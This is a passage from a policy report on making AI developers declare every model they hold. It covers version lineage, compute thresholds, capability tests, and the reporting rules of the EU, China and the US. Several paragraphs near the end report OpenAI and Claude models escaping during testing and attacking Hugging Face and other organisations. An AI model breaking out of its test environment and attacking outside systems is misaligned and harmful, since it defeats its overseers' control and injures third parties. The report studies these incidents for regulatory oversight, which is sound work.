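| Intermediate checkpoint | New entry | Nothing | New entry if early, amendment or nothing if late |
| Fine-tuned version | New entry | Amendment | Amendment, or new entry if abilities change greatly |
| Small adapter file | New entry | Amendment | Same as for a fine-tuned version |
| Compressed copy | New entry | Amendment | Nothing, or amendment if quality falls |
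| Merge of two models | New entry | Amendment if both came from one run, otherwise new entry | Depends on the test results |
| Model trained on another's outputs | New entry | New entry | Nothing if it performs like the original |
| System that routes between models | Nothing | Nothing | New entry if it performs unlike any one of them |

The lineage rule is too lenient about late checkpoints. The 240th of Lark-3's 250 checkpoints has had 96 per cent of the model's main training and would be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. It doesn't need its own entry, but the entry for Lark-3 should record that it exists.

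An adapter is a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model without changing the original file. For a table of 10,000 by 10,000 weights in a model, or 100 million weights, a common type of adapter stores two narrow tables, one 10,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 10,000. The program multiplies these and adds the result to the original table. The adapter has only 320,000 weights, or 0.32 per cent as many, and is useless without the model. A rule based on exact bytes would give the adapter its own entry alongside complete models, and if Larkmoor then added it permanently to Lark-2, the combined file would need another entry. Under the lineage rule, the adapter and the combined file are both amendments to the entry for Lark-2.

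Merging combines the weights of two models, for example by averaging them. *modelDNA* can estimate the proportions from samples of the weights, and its developers tested this on merges with published recipes. The European Commission counts a merged model's training compute as the sum of the compute used to train the models merged. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would therefore produce a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold even though neither original model is. Lark-2 and Lark-2 Coder share a main training run, so a merge of those two should count that run only once.

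Training a model on another's outputs, known as distillation, is the hardest case. Suppose Lark-3 generates two trillion tokens of text, which takes about two operations per weight for each token, or 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Larkmoor keeps the text private and uses it to train a new model with 70 billion weights, which takes another 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission's method counts both amounts but leaves out the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP that went into Lark-3. The new model's total is therefore 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold, however much it has learned from Lark-3.

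The guidelines also list distillation among the techniques a company may use in developing one model, so it is unclear whether a smaller, distilled model with its own large training run counts as a new model. Comparing weights would not help, because Thakur and Khoury's test is designed to separate distilled models from true descendants. The verifier would have to rely on behavioural tests and the developer's word. The declaration should therefore state which models generated the training text.

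A router is a program that sends each question to one of several models, such as a cheaper one for easy questions and a better one for hard questions. It adds no new weights unless it is itself a small model. The Commission's guidelines treat a company's own model as on the market when the company builds it into a product, so each model behind the router is still covered. A declaration should also cover each of these models and list the product's name under every one, because outsiders may know only that name.

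### A minimal entry for one family

The most practical unit is the main training run. Hashes can then tie the entry to particular files, and test results can show which version matters most. An entry for the Lark-2 family might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Main training run | March to June 2025, 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, calculated from 200 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens |
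| Earlier models used | None, either as starting weights or as a source of training text |
| Finished versions | Lark-2, with its hash; Lark-2 Coder, with its hash, made in August 2025 with a further 2.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| Versions with few or no safety measures | None kept |
| Checkpoints | 75, with one combined hash |
| Most capable version | Lark-2 Coder, with its results on agreed tests |

To make the combined hash, Larkmoor would hash each checkpoint and then hash the list of results. It could later prove that any checkpoint was on the list, and it could not add or swap one without changing the combined hash. The 75 checkpoints take up 30 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so a computer that processes one gigabyte a second would hash them in a little over eight hours. A compressed copy would need only a line giving its hash, the original's hash and the compression settings. The number and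 location of copies do not help identify the model, so they could go in a separate part of the declaration.

Three entries like this would cover all 379 of Larkmoor's saved sets of weights. The rule would also need to limit how much later work one entry can cover, or a company could keep training the same model for years without declaring another. The Commission's one-third test for outside companies could set that limit if it also applied to the developer's own further training. Larkmoor would then have to add a new entry for Lark-2 after another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, about 250 times what it used for Lark-2 Coder.

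## Which existing models a threshold would catch

If a baseline declaration has one entry for each main training run, its length depends mostly on the threshold. Existing laws and proposals set the threshold at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. A rule could also cover any model that reaches a certain standard in capability tests. Either way, developers would have to apply the threshold to models they finished years ago, some of which may have poor records.

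### Three compute thresholds

The two higher figures are already law, while 10²⁴ comes from a proposed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits apply to new training, but a baseline declaration could use the 10²⁴ figure too.

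| Threshold | Status | Known models above it in mid-2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Proposed treaty | 50 to 100 (rough estimate) | None |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU law | 33, with 22 more in doubt | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California and New York law | 2 | About 30 by the start of 2027 |

The count of 33 comes from Epoch AI, a research group that searched recent releases, leaderboards and the most downloaded open models. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. For eight models it gives no figure, but infers from their performance and their developers' resources that they are above the threshold. Another 22 models are probably below 10²⁵, but Epoch could not rule them out. Developers would know whether most of these are above the threshold, so a declaration would settle many cases that outsiders can't.

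Only two models on Epoch's list have estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 such models by 2027, with a range of 10 to 80. The forecast for 10²⁵ is from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

The estimate of 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ is now out of date, because developers have released many more models in the 18 months since. It was plausible at the time, when Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ and the number above 10²⁴ had to be between 33 and that total. These counts leave out models that developers have never made public, so a complete baseline would include more models.

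### Estimating the compute of an old model

For a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula 6 × P × D gives

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is 10 per cent below the EU threshold. But this covers only pretraining, the main run in which the model learns to predict text. If the developer used a further 20 per cent for later training, the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the model would be above the threshold.

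Pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. At 90 per cent, the total in this example would be exactly 10²⁵ FLOP. Newer models depend more on other methods, such as training on text from another model, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever worked. A developer can therefore work out most of the training compute for a typical 2023 model from the number of weights and tokens, but needs records of every stage for a 2026 model.

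Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer counts the computation meant to improve the model's capabilities before release. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating training text that the developer keeps private. The developer does not count tests that only measure the model or, as in the example of distilling Lark-3, the original training of any model that wrote the training text. Rijo points out that California's definition also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

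A developer that has lost some records can still reconstruct part of the calculation. It can get the number of weights from the weight file, but many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and the formula needs that smaller number. If a model uses an eighth of its weights for each token, the full number would make the estimate eight times too high. The model's code normally shows the right proportion. The weight file doesn't record the number of training tokens, so the developer has to find that in a paper, an inventory of the data or somebody's notes. Without any of these, it can make the rougher estimate from chips and dates.

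If none of this survives, the model's test scores give a rough idea of its training compute. For each test, Epoch AI fits a curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known. It uses each curve to convert the model's score into a compute estimate, then takes the median across the tests. When Epoch checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Two of the seven estimates it published were above 10²⁵ FLOP when the true figure was below it. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10²⁴ was estimated at 2.0 × 10²⁵.

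Some estimates also depend on compute figures that another company has not published. The start-up Inflection reported that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4. Epoch estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold. But Epoch lists Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10²⁵, the amount Inflection reported for Inflection-2, because the newer model performs better.

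Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer may use an estimate that it believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. Six models on Epoch's list have estimates of 1.2 × 10²⁵ or less, so an error of that size could mean that any of them is actually below the threshold. A baseline rule should say what a developer must do in such cases, and the safest option is to require it to declare the model, give the range and explain which records are missing. An unnecessary entry is little work for the developer, whereas permission to leave out every doubtful model would give it a reason to lose its records.

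### Stronger models from less compute

Public estimates of the newest models' compute may also be too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), stated that public estimates had typically been too high and that Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

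*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes later training such as reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replies that because the claim covers only "most" models, the largest Claude models could still be above 10²⁶, though Nesov has to guess which ones those are.

Since California's threshold also counts later training, most of the 2026 Claude models are apparently below it. Anthropic would still be covered if it had trained just one model above the threshold, because the law applies to any person that "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, as National Law Review explains. A baseline declaration lists individual models, so with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations it could include Anthropic's largest model and omit several others that were frontier models when released.

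Anthropic's statement also matters for the debate about a lower threshold. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for safety rules. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the threshold at about 100 times below the 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models, and reports Sacks's concern that smaller developers would bear costs meant for the largest. For most of the 2026 Claude models, though, the gap is less than a factor of ten. The concern about costs also applies less to a declaration than to mandatory testing, because a small developer would have few models to list.

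One likely reason for the high public estimates is that training methods have improved. Inferring compute from test scores assumes that a new model needed about as much compute as older models with the same scores. Epoch AI did not use this method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because the result would probably have been too high.

According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls several times a year, and possibly tenfold or more, though the estimates are very uncertain. If it falls by a factor of g each year, a model that takes C FLOP now could be matched after t years with

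C / gᵗ

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If g is 3, a developer could have matched it three years later with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and if g is 10, with about 2 × 10²². Both figures are below even the 10²⁴ threshold.

A fixed compute threshold therefore catches older models while missing newer ones that are just as capable. A baseline declaration has this problem from the first day, because it covers several years of models at once. A regulator could try to correct for this by using a lower threshold for newer models. If the threshold were 10²⁵ for models from 2023 and fell by a factor of three each year, it would be about 4 × 10²³ for models from 2026. But the list could then include hundreds of models, most of them far from the frontier. Epoch AI points out that regulators may instead have to raise their thresholds to keep the number of models manageable,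 which would exclude even more of the efficient ones.

### Testing what finished models can do

EU law already classifies models by capability as well as compute. Article 3 of the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have them, but its developer can argue that it is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

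The Act's Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider:

- the number of weights, the training data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results in tests, including how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users
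- its number of registered end users.

The Commission could apply most of these to an old model, but the last two are of little use for assessing a model that the developer has retired or never released.

The comparison with "the most advanced" models causes a different problem. GPT-4 was one of them in 2023 and no longer is, although it can still do everything it could do then. Rijo reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a broader definition, which covers any model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. That definition would still exclude most old models. A baseline declaration needs a standard that stays the same when better models come out.

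Dangerous abilities can provide such a standard. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. To test for this, a developer might ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without the model, and measure how much more often they succeed with it. A model that helped them enough to cross the threshold would stay above it even after better models appeared.

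Capability tests can also distinguish models trained with similar amounts of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. Anthropic did not test all the models under the same conditions, so small differences mean little. But a threshold of 135 would catch 3.7 Sonnet and not 3.5 Sonnet, even though Epoch's compute estimates for the two are nearly equal, at 3.4 × 10²⁵ and 3.6 × 10²⁵.

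But a test score is less permanent than a compute figure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the limit on how much computing power agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, could use during tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that this changed both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve. A model that failed a hacking test in 2024 under a tight limit might pass today with the same weights, a higher compute limit and better tools. Scores can also rise as testers learn how to prompt a model more effectively.

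Further training changes the weights and can raise capability more. Mistral did this with Large 4 shortly before release, but a developer could also do it with a model it had stored for years. Anyone with enough chips could further train an open-weight model without telling the original developer. A developer can't retest a model it has deleted, though it may still have the records to estimate the model's training compute.

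A capability rule would therefore have to fix the date of the test, the tools and the computing budget, and set the threshold for declaration somewhat below the level that causes concern. If regulators worried about models that scored 140 on Anthropic's index, a threshold of 130 would leave room for an improvement as large as the one from 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet. Developers would also need to retest a model when they trained it further or when much better tools became available. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers review their registry entries twice a year, and they could check for such changes then. The proposal would also let developers keep full information on only the most capable models in a family, which would limit the number of tests.

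When the California Department of Technology recommends changes to the state's threshold, it must consider whether developers can tell early on that they are covered, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can check the result, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Early notice matters little for a model that already exists. A compute threshold is simpler to apply than a capability test if the training records survive. Outsiders can repeat a capability test if the developer gives them access to the model, but they mostly have to trust the developer's compute figures for an old training run.

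### Three models under both kinds of threshold

OpenAI's GPT-4 is a large, old model, and its open-weight gpt-oss-120B, from 2025, is newer and smaller. The third example is an internal Anthropic model from November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

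| | GPT-4 | gpt-oss-120B | Anthropic's November model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (estimate) | About 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Not public |
| Above 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Above 10²⁵ | Yes | No | Probably |
| Above 10²⁶ | No | No | Unknown |
| Among the most advanced in late 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| Who can test it for dangerous abilities | OpenAI, if it kept the weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Anthropic and anyone it gives access |

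GPT-4 is above a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, but would fall below one set relative to today's best models. One reason to list it anyway is that OpenAI could train its stored weights further.

The same threshold misses gpt-oss-120B, which took about a quarter of GPT-4's estimated compute to train, though Scher and colleagues described it in 2025 as near the frontier. This omission does little harm because the weights are public and anyone can test them. Missing a private model of the same size would be more serious. By Epoch's estimates of progress, such a model trained in late 2026 could also be much more capable than gpt-oss-120B.

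Compute thresholds might miss the November model, even though a declaration would be most useful for a model like this. It may be one of the strongest models in existence, and outsiders know about it only because Anthropic chose to include it in a chart. If Anthropic trained it as efficiently as most of its 2026 releases, its training compute could be below 10²⁶ FLOP.

A model can also do harm before its developer releases it. OpenAI asked for a stronger state law after its models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). California has since published recommendations for independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations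 are not yet law.

The most workable rule for a baseline would combine the two approaches. A developer would declare every finished model above 10²⁵ FLOP, along with any model below that threshold that outperformed the developer's best released model or had one of a short list of dangerous abilities. Comparing a model with the developer's others should be easy because developers already test their models during and after training. This rule would catch GPT-4 and Anthropic's November model, but would catch gpt-oss-120B only if it had a dangerous ability.

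Under this rule, Larkmoor would have to declare Lark-2 and Lark-3 because of their training compute. Even if better methods had let it train Lark-3 with only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to declare the model because Lark-3 outperforms everything Larkmoor has released. The small model distilled from Lark-3, at 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is harder to catch. Larkmoor would have to declare it if it outperformed Lark-2. Otherwise, whether Larkmoor had to declare it would depend on tests for dangerous abilities. If Larkmoor had never run those tests, a verifier would find no reason in its compute records to ask about the model.

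## What developers must already report in the EU, China and the United States

A baseline declaration would add to the reports that developers already make. This section compares existing regimes with such a declaration on five points: what triggers the duty to report, whether it covers models older than the rule, what the developer files, who sees the filing, and whether the developer must say where it stores the weights. No regime in the EU, China or the United States requires a full list of existing models. Among laws in force, the EU's AI Act comes closest. A 2023 US order came closer in its wording, because it required developers to report who owned and possessed the weights of powerful models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

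### The EU's notice and public list

The AI Act places its duties on "providers". A provider is a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, according to the current text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether free or paid. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this includes offering a model through downloads, cloud services or programming interfaces, and building it into the company's own applications. The duties apply wherever the provider is based.

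The duty to notify applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for roughly the frontier models, which it identifies mainly by the 10²⁵ threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must give notice within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice must include enough information to show that the model qualifies, usually an estimate of its training compute.

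A provider that wants an exception argues for it in the same notice. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a weak argument does not delay them. The Commission can also designate a model that it discovers without a notice, which lets it fill gaps in its records, but only after it learns of the model from another source.

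Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list resembles the simplest version of a baseline declaration because it shows that a model exists and that the EU regards it as a frontier model. It need not include the training compute, checkpoints or number of copies.

Under Article 53, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces as amended, each provider must also write more detailed technical documentation and keep it current, but has to give it to the AI Office only on request. The documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. National authorities can ask the AI Office to obtain it for them, and both they and the Office must keep it confidential.

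This second duty also applies to general-purpose models without systemic risk, so it covers far more models than the notice. The European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as a rough test of whether a language model is general-purpose. By Epoch AI's counts from mid-2025, about ten times as many models were above that figure as above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

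Providers of free and open-source models do not have to write the documentation unless the model has systemic risk. Larkmoor would therefore not have to write it for Lark-1 if the model's licence met the conditions. It would still have to publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy.

Neither the notice nor the documentation has to list the sites where the weights are stored. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, but they can do so without telling the Commission which buildings hold the weights.

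### Models on the market before August 2025

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. *Article 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

This is the closest that any law in force comes to a baseline, since it brings models from before the rule into the same system as new ones. It also means the EU's records could remain incomplete for some time. All 33 models that Epoch AI counted above 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025 predate the rules, so the providers of those that were on the EU market by then have the later deadline. If a list omitted GPT-4 in late 2026, for example, that would not show that OpenAI had broken the law.

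Article 111 does not specify what happens if a provider withdraws an old model before August 2027. The provider could argue that it has nothing left to bring into compliance, even if it keeps the weights. The Commission could reasonably reply that, as worded, the duty depends on whether the provider placed the model on the market in the past, not on whether it still sells it. But much of what the Act requires, such as documentation for companies that build on the model, makes little sense for a product that nobody can buy. A baseline rule would avoid this problem by basing the duty on possession of the weights.

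The deadline also depends on what counts as one model. Suppose Larkmoor released Lark-2 in the EU in July 2025 and Lark-2 Coder that September. Because the Commission's guidelines count the two as one model, Larkmoor could argue that the 2027 deadline applies to both. If Lark-2 Coder were a separate model, Larkmoor would have had to notify the Commission in 2025.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it postpones many duties for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028 and gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and they have their own EU database. The date for older general-purpose models is still 2 August 2027, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application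 dates and transitional provisions*.

### The Code of Practice and the first information requests

Providers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, at least until the EU adopts a formal standard. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's underlying duties and show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means.

For a new model with systemic risk, the Code adds several steps between the notice and the launch. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes them:

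- Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before launch, the company confirms a safety and security framework, which explains how it will assess and reduce risks.
- Within five business days of confirming it, the company gives the AI Office the framework without redactions.
- Before release, it submits a report on the model's risks, tests and safety measures.

These steps suit a model that is on its way to market. A model from 2024 is already past all of them, so the only deadline left for a signatory is the general one of August 2027. Under the Code, signatories also keep an internal register of where they store weights, but they do not routinely file it.

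Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, criticises the Code for specifying where companies must disclose something but letting them decide what is relevant and how to describe it. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities, it counted the model's refusals as successes. This was cautious, since it avoids mistaking unwillingness for inability, but nothing obliged OpenAI to present it as a choice. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office write its own list of where such judgements arise, so that it can compare companies. A declaration of models would raise the same concern if the regulator let companies decide what counts as an entry.

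Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers, evaluate their models itself and request corrective measures. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler concludes that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose or pose systemic risk, and to have drafted the documentation.

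Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an analysis by the legal writer Zhang Ying, puts the number of recipients at more than 30, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission has not published the full list. A company that gives a false, incomplete or misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

Such requests could produce something close to a baseline for released models. The Commission could ask each provider to name every above-threshold model it has ever placed on the EU market, and could fine a provider that left one out. This would need no new law, though providers of older models might object that their deadline had not arrived. The Commission would also have to know which companies to ask. A harder question is whether it could demand the same information about models a company has never released.

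### The dispute over unreleased models

Several parts of the AI Act suggest that it does not cover such models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2 exempts models that a developer creates and uses solely for scientific research, as well as any research, testing or development done before a model is placed on the market. A company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. Zhang argues that together these provisions tie duties such as documentation, testing and incident reporting to release, because the legislators had a finished, static product in mind.

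In 2026, a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. OpenAI models also attacked Hugging Face, in an incident disclosed that July. Zhang describes the OpenAI model as an internal research model that the company never intended to release, so even a complete list of released models would not have included it.

The case for covering unreleased models relies partly on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, a passage from the Act's introduction. It exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". One natural reading is that the internal-use exemption does not apply to frontier models. But under the same recital, the duties begin when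 a model reaches the market, and the recital repeats the exclusion for research. A recital can help a court interpret an article but does not create a duty by itself.

The European Commission's FAQ counts internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. If Larkmoor's staff rely on Lark-3 to keep the company's public chat service running, the Commission could treat the model as being on the market. If researchers only run experiments on it, the research exemption fits better. Most companies probably do both, and a regulator would have to ask questions inside the company to find out which use dominates.

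The timing of the notice also supports coverage, but mainly for models that the company means to sell. The notice can fall due months before release, so the Act clearly reaches some models that are not yet on the market. If the company means to keep a model, however, it can reply that it will never be that model's provider.

Article 2 also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the research exemption. That phrase does not fit an accidental escape well, even if the AI agent then acts in the real world by attacking another company's servers. Elsewhere, the Act uses it for planned trials of high-risk systems, which a provider describes to the authorities in advance and usually needs approval to run.

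The Commission may do better to rely on the duty to assess risks. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, not only from its sale or use. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter think the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic already have these duties for models they sell, so the Commission could make this argument without treating every experimental model as a product.

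OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office and the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required an incident report in that case but may not require one in future cases.

The text better supports the companies' position when a model is used only for research and has no connection to a product. The Commission has a stronger case when staff use the model to deliver a service, or when the company later releases it in some form. Models released after testing come under the Act anyway, so the lasting gap is models that nobody outside the company ever uses. A baseline declaration would need to cover them explicitly.

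The first enforcement cases may clarify some of this. In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the escapes (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the AI Office's requests to leading providers dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

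On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The Commission had not opened them as of 6 December, but according to Stanciuc it could do so before the end of the month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Even a decision against the companies might not require developers to list unreleased models, because the Commission could find that the companies had assessed risks badly without deciding that each internal model needed its own notice.

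### China's filings

China began registering algorithms earlier than the EU or the United States. A 2024 review by the research group Convergence Analysis traces the system to rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app. The rules took effect in March 2022 and apply to services with "public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities". In 2023 China extended the registration requirement to services that synthesise voices, images and text. It then extended the requirement to generative AI in general, through interim measures in force since August 2023.

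Algorithm filing in China mostly happens after launch. Within ten working days of starting the service, the company uses an online system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to submit its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a description for the public. The regulator has 30 working days to process a complete file. It then publishes the entry and issues a number that the company must display on its site or app. The company must report changes within ten working days.

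For chatbots and similar services, the 2023 measures also require a security assessment, and the regulator has built a second and more demanding filing process around it. The company applies through the internet office of its province, which examines the material and passes it to the national regulator. The file typically includes:

- a security assessment
- the terms of service
- the rules that staff followed when labelling training data
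- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions.

A company that only connects its app to a model that has already passed this process can file a simpler registration with the local office.

The public lists give each service's name, company, province and filing date. They contained 302 generative AI services at the end of 2024 and 346 at the end of March 2025, and have continued to grow.

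These totals do not measure how many models exist. The 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a developer could keep a frontier model for its own staff and file nothing. One set of weights can also appear many times. If three Chinese companies each built a chatbot on the open-weight Lark-1, the lists could show three services, and the public entries have no hash or training date that would let a reader discover the shared model.

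The duty to file comes from offering a service to the public, so it applies to a model from 2021 if a company offers it today. When a company closes a service, the 2022 rules require it to cancel the filing within 20 working days, even if it keeps the weights. A baseline declaration would instead keep the model on the list for as long as the developer held a copy.

Convergence Analysis concludes that China uses its registry mainly to align algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social aims. This would explain why the regulator asks for blocked keywords, which show how a service handles forbidden topics. Storage sites and numbers of copies matter little for that purpose, and the rules do not require developers to report them.

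China's draft export controls from October 2026 are closer to a rule about weights. They list 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

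This registration applies only when technology is exported, so the authorities could use it to learn about some copies of a model outside China, but not about copies that stay in the country. It would cover an already-trained model only once somebody exported it.

### The revoked federal order in the United States

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 contained the closest match to a baseline declaration in any of the three jurisdictions. It told the Commerce Department to require companies to report on "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that could pose serious risks to security. As Convergence Analysis sets out, the companies had to report on a continuing basis:

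- current or planned training, with the measures that protected it
- the ownership and possession of the weights, with the physical and digital measures that protected them
- the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do harm.

The second item made possession itself reportable, so a developer could not have avoided reporting by keeping a model off the market. It also raised the case in which one company owns the weights and another holds them. It did not explicitly mention storage sites. A company that described its physical security honestly would probably have had to mention the buildings, but it could have left out their addresses and the number of copies of the weights.

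The order was much weaker on older models. Its interim threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was higher than the training compute of any model known at the time, so developers would at first have had no finished models to report. The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report where the clusters were, but it was less explicit about where model weights were stored.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's export control bureau proposed a rule to turn the order into a regular survey, after a pilot earlier that year. Companies would have had to tell the bureau every quarter whether they had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP or planned one within six months, or had acquired a large enough cluster. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, including the one about ownership and possession of weights, and companies would have had 30 days to answer.

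Under the draft, training runs and computing clusters triggered the questions, so a company that had finished its only large model before the rule and planned no more training might never have received them. A company that did receive them could have had to answer for its older models as well. The department could have reached companies that had stopped training by making possession of the weights a trigger too.

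Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. In December 2025 he signed an order directing the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national AI model reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. That instruction did not itself require any developer to report a model.

### California, New York and Illinois

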